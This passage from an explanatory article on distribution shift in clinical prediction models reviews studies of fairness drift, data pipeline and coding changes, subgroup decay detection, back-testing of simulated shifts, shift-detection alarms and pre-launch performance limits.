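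When they combined hospitals into four regions and used 5,000 patients from each, AUROC and calibration became much more stable, but the median gap was still 4 points. They conclude that combining hospitals does not remove the disparity. But chance could explain most of it. If a test set includes 60 deaths in the minority group and 240 in the majority, and the true false-negative rate is 30% in both, sampling error alone produces a median gap of about 4.5 points. For models moved from the Midwest to the West, the gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from −7.7 to 17.4.

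In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) tested a Stanford model that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery on a much larger group, 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration. Prolonged use occurred in 34.3% of these patients, compared with 14.7% at Stanford, and AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70.

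Label shift alone does not explain these results, although they resemble it. It would have left AUROC unchanged and roughly tripled every patient's odds of prolonged use, so the model would have underestimated all risks. Instead, the model underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones. A developer who had simulated label shift with the correct rise in prevalence would still have predicted the wrong calibration.

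AUROC also differed between groups. It was 0.63 for patients who had taken opioids before surgery and 0.68 for those who had not, and 0.68 for Hispanic patients compared with 0.70 for others. Naderalvojoud and colleagues describe performance at Stanford as equal across groups, but that test had only 8,301 patients. In a group of 1,000 with 150 cases, AUROC has a standard error of about 0.024, so the Stanford test could have missed a gap of 0.02. Retraining on the veterans' records raised overall AUROC to 0.82 but did not remove the gap between patients who had taken opioids before surgery and those who had not.

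Among earlier opioid users, the risk threshold at which treating everyone stops being worthwhile rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5. This finding needed no simulation, because in the paper's net-benefit calculation, which weighs correct treatment against unnecessary treatment, that threshold always equals the group's prevalence.

### Fairness over ten years

A model can also become less fair over time without being moved to a new hospital. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) defines fairness drift as performance changing differently across groups over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1.74 million operations on American veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014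 to 2023.

Fairness gaps drifted both in the original models and in versions that the researchers updated whenever overall calibration worsened. The updates sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened a gap. Even an update that changes everyone's score equally can affect the gap. Suppose 10% of the women and 3% of the men who will develop pneumonia have scores just below the threshold. Raising all scores slightly lifts women's true-positive rate by 10 points and men's by 3, which narrows the gap if women started with the lower rate and widens it if they started with the higher one. Developers who plan to recalibrate a model can simulate it together with its updating rule.

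Two changes in the veterans' data would be easy to simulate. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. Neither can explain a drift in an original model's true-positive rates, because the first is a demographic shift by sex and the second, as a pure label shift, leaves error rates fixed. Some of the movement between quarters must also be noise. With about 3,700 operations on women per quarter and a death rate of at most 1%, each quarterly true-positive rate for deaths among women depends on fewer than 40 people.

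### Changes in the data pipeline

Most generators leave out changes in how a hospital records or delivers its data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of a different data pipeline separately from the effect of time. It used a model that predicts infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* at the University of Michigan's hospital.

The researchers had developed the model on a research database, which receives records after a delay of a day to a week. Daily predictions needed faster data, so they built a second pipeline with a delay of under eight hours. They ran the model on live data for a year without showing its scores to clinical staff, so the predictions could not influence care. Afterwards they extracted the same patients' records again from the research database:

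| | 2019–20, research database | 2020–21, research database | 2020–21, live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

AUROC rose by 0.005 due to time (the difference between the first two columns) and fell by 0.016 due to the pipeline (the difference between the last two). The total decline of 0.011 was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.033 to 0.056, so this is weak evidence that pipelines generally matter more than time.

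Most of the change in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, came with time. The score is hard to interpret here as a measure of calibration. Only 0.7% of patients developed the infection, so predicting 0.7% for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.007. A score of 0.189 means that the model's outputs were far too high to serve as probabilities, and the rise in the score mostly reflects higher predicted risks for patients who did not develop the infection.

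The most useful result came from swapping one group of features at a time. In the first half of the year, replacing the live medication histories with those from the research database raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The team had assembled the live histories from both pipelines because recent records had not yet reached the research database. Deleting medication records at random would simulate this problem poorly, because recent records are affected most. A better generator would store when each record became available and hide any that had not arrived when the model made its prediction.

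Hospitals can also check the pipeline directly by running both versions on the same patients for a few weeks. The check doesn't require outcome data, since a patient should get the same score from either version. At Michigan the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9. They differed by more than 0.5 in 46 hospital stays, 41 of which included many days when the live pipeline had failed to run. The study's main results cover all patients together, so a hospital would have to compare the scores by group to find out whether missing data affect one group more.

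A change in medical codes can have a similar effect. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each year of MIMIC-IV records from a Boston hospital, from 2008 to 2019, to predict hospital deaths. The hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases during this period, and the models generally did worse on years from the other side of the switch, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad categories that exist in both versions. The share of patients who died was stable, so a label shift generator would not have produced a similar drop in performance.

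The researchers found that years with similar data also had similar model performance (p < 0.05), and proposed monitoring the data for early warning. But the test compares two ways of splitting 12 consecutive years into an earlier and a later group, so any two measures that change steadily over that period would pass it. The anonymised dates can also be wrong by a year. The study measured overall performance, not gaps between patient groups.

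Developers can prepare for a new coding system, unlike a pandemic. They can translate old test records into the new codes and evaluate the model on each group. Where one old code corresponds to many new ones, they can repeat the test with several plausible translations.

### Finding which patients are affected

When a pipeline fault affects only some patients, the overall loss of performance may be small. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that looks for groups with large losses. The user sets the smallest group and the smallest loss worth investigating. SHIFT first tests whether covariate shift or concept shift has caused a larger loss in any group of at least that size. If so, it tests which features could account for the loss.

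The researchers applied it to a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, trained at an academic hospital and moved to one that serves mainly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 42% of patients at the second hospital. For both types of shift, the leading explanation was the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals extracted differently. After the researchers corrected the discrepancy, covariate shift no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

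A developer could have simulated this fault by changing how the feature counts visits, such as by leaving out visits to other hospitals. A generator that made patients visit emergency departments more often would have been the wrong test, because it changes what patients do, not just what is recorded. A counting fault needs corrected data, while a real change in visits may need a new model.

SHIFT needs outcomes from the new setting and can miss real problems. In one simulation with 8,000 records from each setting, it detected a concept shift confined to one group only 56% of the time. Its second stage can instead flag too many features when the dataset is small, because it flags each feature as a possible explanation unless the data contradict that.

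### Back-testing a simulation

None of these studies checked a simulated forecast against what later happened. Developers can do this with old records, in a procedure called back-testing:

1. **Freeze the data at a past date.** If the date is the end of 2018, keep only what the hospital had recorded by then, in the form it had then. Later corrections would give the simulation information that developers did not have.
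2. **Write down a forecast.** Choose the generators and severities as for a real launch, from past changes and expert judgement, and record the expected results for each group with their uncertainty.
3. **Open the later records.** Score the same fixed model on 2019 and the following years.
4. **Rerun the simulation with the real size of the shift.** This separates a wrong guess about severity from a wrong choice of generator.

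The screening model from earlier, with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, illustrates the last step. In 2018 a group's prevalence is 30% and the model's positive predictive value is 77%. The developers expect a label shift that lowers prevalence to 20%, so they forecast a positive predictive value of 67%. Prevalence actually falls to 15%, and the positive predictive value is 50%. Rerunning the generator at 15% prevalence gives 59%. Of the 17-point error, about 8 points came from underestimating the fall in prevalence and about 9 from something label shift does not include, perhaps milder cases that are harder to detect.

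The forecast should also be more accurate than the simplest alternative, assuming that nothing will change. In the example, that assumption would have been 27 points off, so the simulation was useful despite its errors. The test should cover more than one date, because a single lucky or unlucky period could decide the result, but several dates before the same pandemic are not independent tests. Periods when staff acted on the model's predictions are harder to use, since successful treatment can make a correct warning look false.

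A brief search turned up no published back-test of this kind, although one may exist. 3S Testing predicted British results in a similar way, but across countries and with real information about the British patients. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest case across time. It compared five ways of training a model, using both simulated drift and real data from later years. The paper's method, ADAPT, prepares a model for the worst of many mixtures of past and current models.

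The simulation covered 15 periods of gradual drift with one sudden change. The real test used suicide-risk models from a Boston hospital network, trained on data up to various past years and applied to patients in 2020. ADAPT performed best in both. On the real data, its average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.850 for TransGLM, which came second, and 0.808 for maximin, the lowest of the five methods. These three ranked in the same order in the simulation when recent data were scarce. As the amount of recent data grew in the simulation, TransGLM fell behind a model trained on the current period alone, which did not happen in the real test.

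The agreement covers the ranking of methods but not the size of any loss. The researchers invented the simulated relations instead of fitting them to the hospital's records. They also generated each period partly by mixing earlier periods, which matches ADAPT's assumption that the future will resemble such mixtures.

The ADAPT evaluation measures ageing in a way that would be useful in a back-test. It compares an old model with one trained in the year of the test, and divides the difference in AUROC by the newer model's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the loss is 0.03 ÷ 0.30, or 10%. In the Boston data, ADAPT lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight, while a model trained on a single year lost more than 17% after eight. Raw AUROCs would be misleading because some years are easier to predict. ADAPT's models averaged only 0.815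 when tested on their own training years, so the older ones would seem to have improved by 2020.

### Testing the alarms

Simulated shifts can also test the system that will monitor a model after launch. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, did this for a model that detects diabetic eye disease, using 130,486 images of the retina. The best of their three detection methods trains a second network to distinguish new images from the original ones. The method signals a shift if that network does better than chance on images held back from its training.

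For each simulated shift, all the new images came from one subgroup. The table shows how reliably the alarm responded when the test itself used 500 new images, along with the model's true-positive rate for disease that needs a referral. That rate was 66% over all images.

| New images come only from | Training images for the alarm | Detection rate | Model's true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 100 | 100% | 54% |
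| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 100% | 82% |
| Images of the lowest acceptable quality | 500 | 100% | 66% |
| Women | 30,000 | 79% | 66% |

The alarm's sensitivity to a shift has little to do with how much harm the shift does. The alarm reliably detected a shift to patients with other eye diseases, even though the model caught a larger share of target-disease cases among them than usual. It had trouble detecting a shift to women, but the true-positive rate was the same for women and men, so missing that shift would have done little harm. Developers should run the performance test and the alarm test on the same scenarios, and put most of their effort into alarms for harmful shifts.

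Native American patients had the lowest true-positive rate of any ethnic group, at 50%. Judging from the published accuracies, that rate is based on about 45 images with disease, so its standard error is more than 7 percentage points.

These simulations also show how long a clinic would need to detect a shift. A clinic that takes 50 images a day would need 20 days to collect 500 images for training the alarm and 500 for the test. Detecting a shift to women would take 20 months. Real shifts are usually milder than a complete change to one subgroup, and the detection rate fell when Koch and colleagues over-represented poor-quality images by smaller amounts. At the 5% false-alarm rate they used, a weekly test would produce two or three false alarms a year. They recommend trying the alarms on records of past shifts before using them on a live product.

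### Launch limits and what to monitor

Developers can turn a simulated result into a launch limit by finding how severe a shift must be before the model stops being acceptable. Suppose a hospital requires a positive predictive value of at least 50% in every group. The screening model meets this only where prevalence is above 11%. If developers use a second generator and estimate that milder cases could lower the true-positive rate to 70%, the limit rises to 12.5%. The hospital could then decline to launch the model in clinics where prevalence is below 12.5%, and review it wherever prevalence falls towards that level.

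The same curves help a hospital choose what to monitor. If the main danger is a change in which patients arrive or in how the pipeline delivers their data, monitoring the features may be enough. Concept shift, which caused most of the large losses between American states in WhyShift, can leave the features unchanged, so the hospital has to collect outcomes to detect it. The number of alerts also matters. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. Its users then temporarily switched it off. A simulation can estimate how many alerts staff would get under each scenario, and staff can say in advance how many they could handle.

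*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists whether and when a hospital should pause a model that has become less fair among its unresolved problems. Agreeing on a rule before launch would at least prevent people from changing the limit afterwards. For example, a hospital could pause the screening model for review if the model detects fewer than 35 of 50 confirmed cases in any group. If the true-positive rate is still 80%, a group would fall below this limit by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate has dropped to 60%, the group would fall below it about 90% of the time. In a group with a prevalence of 10%, the hospital would need to follow about 500 people, including those the model did not flag, to find 50 cases.
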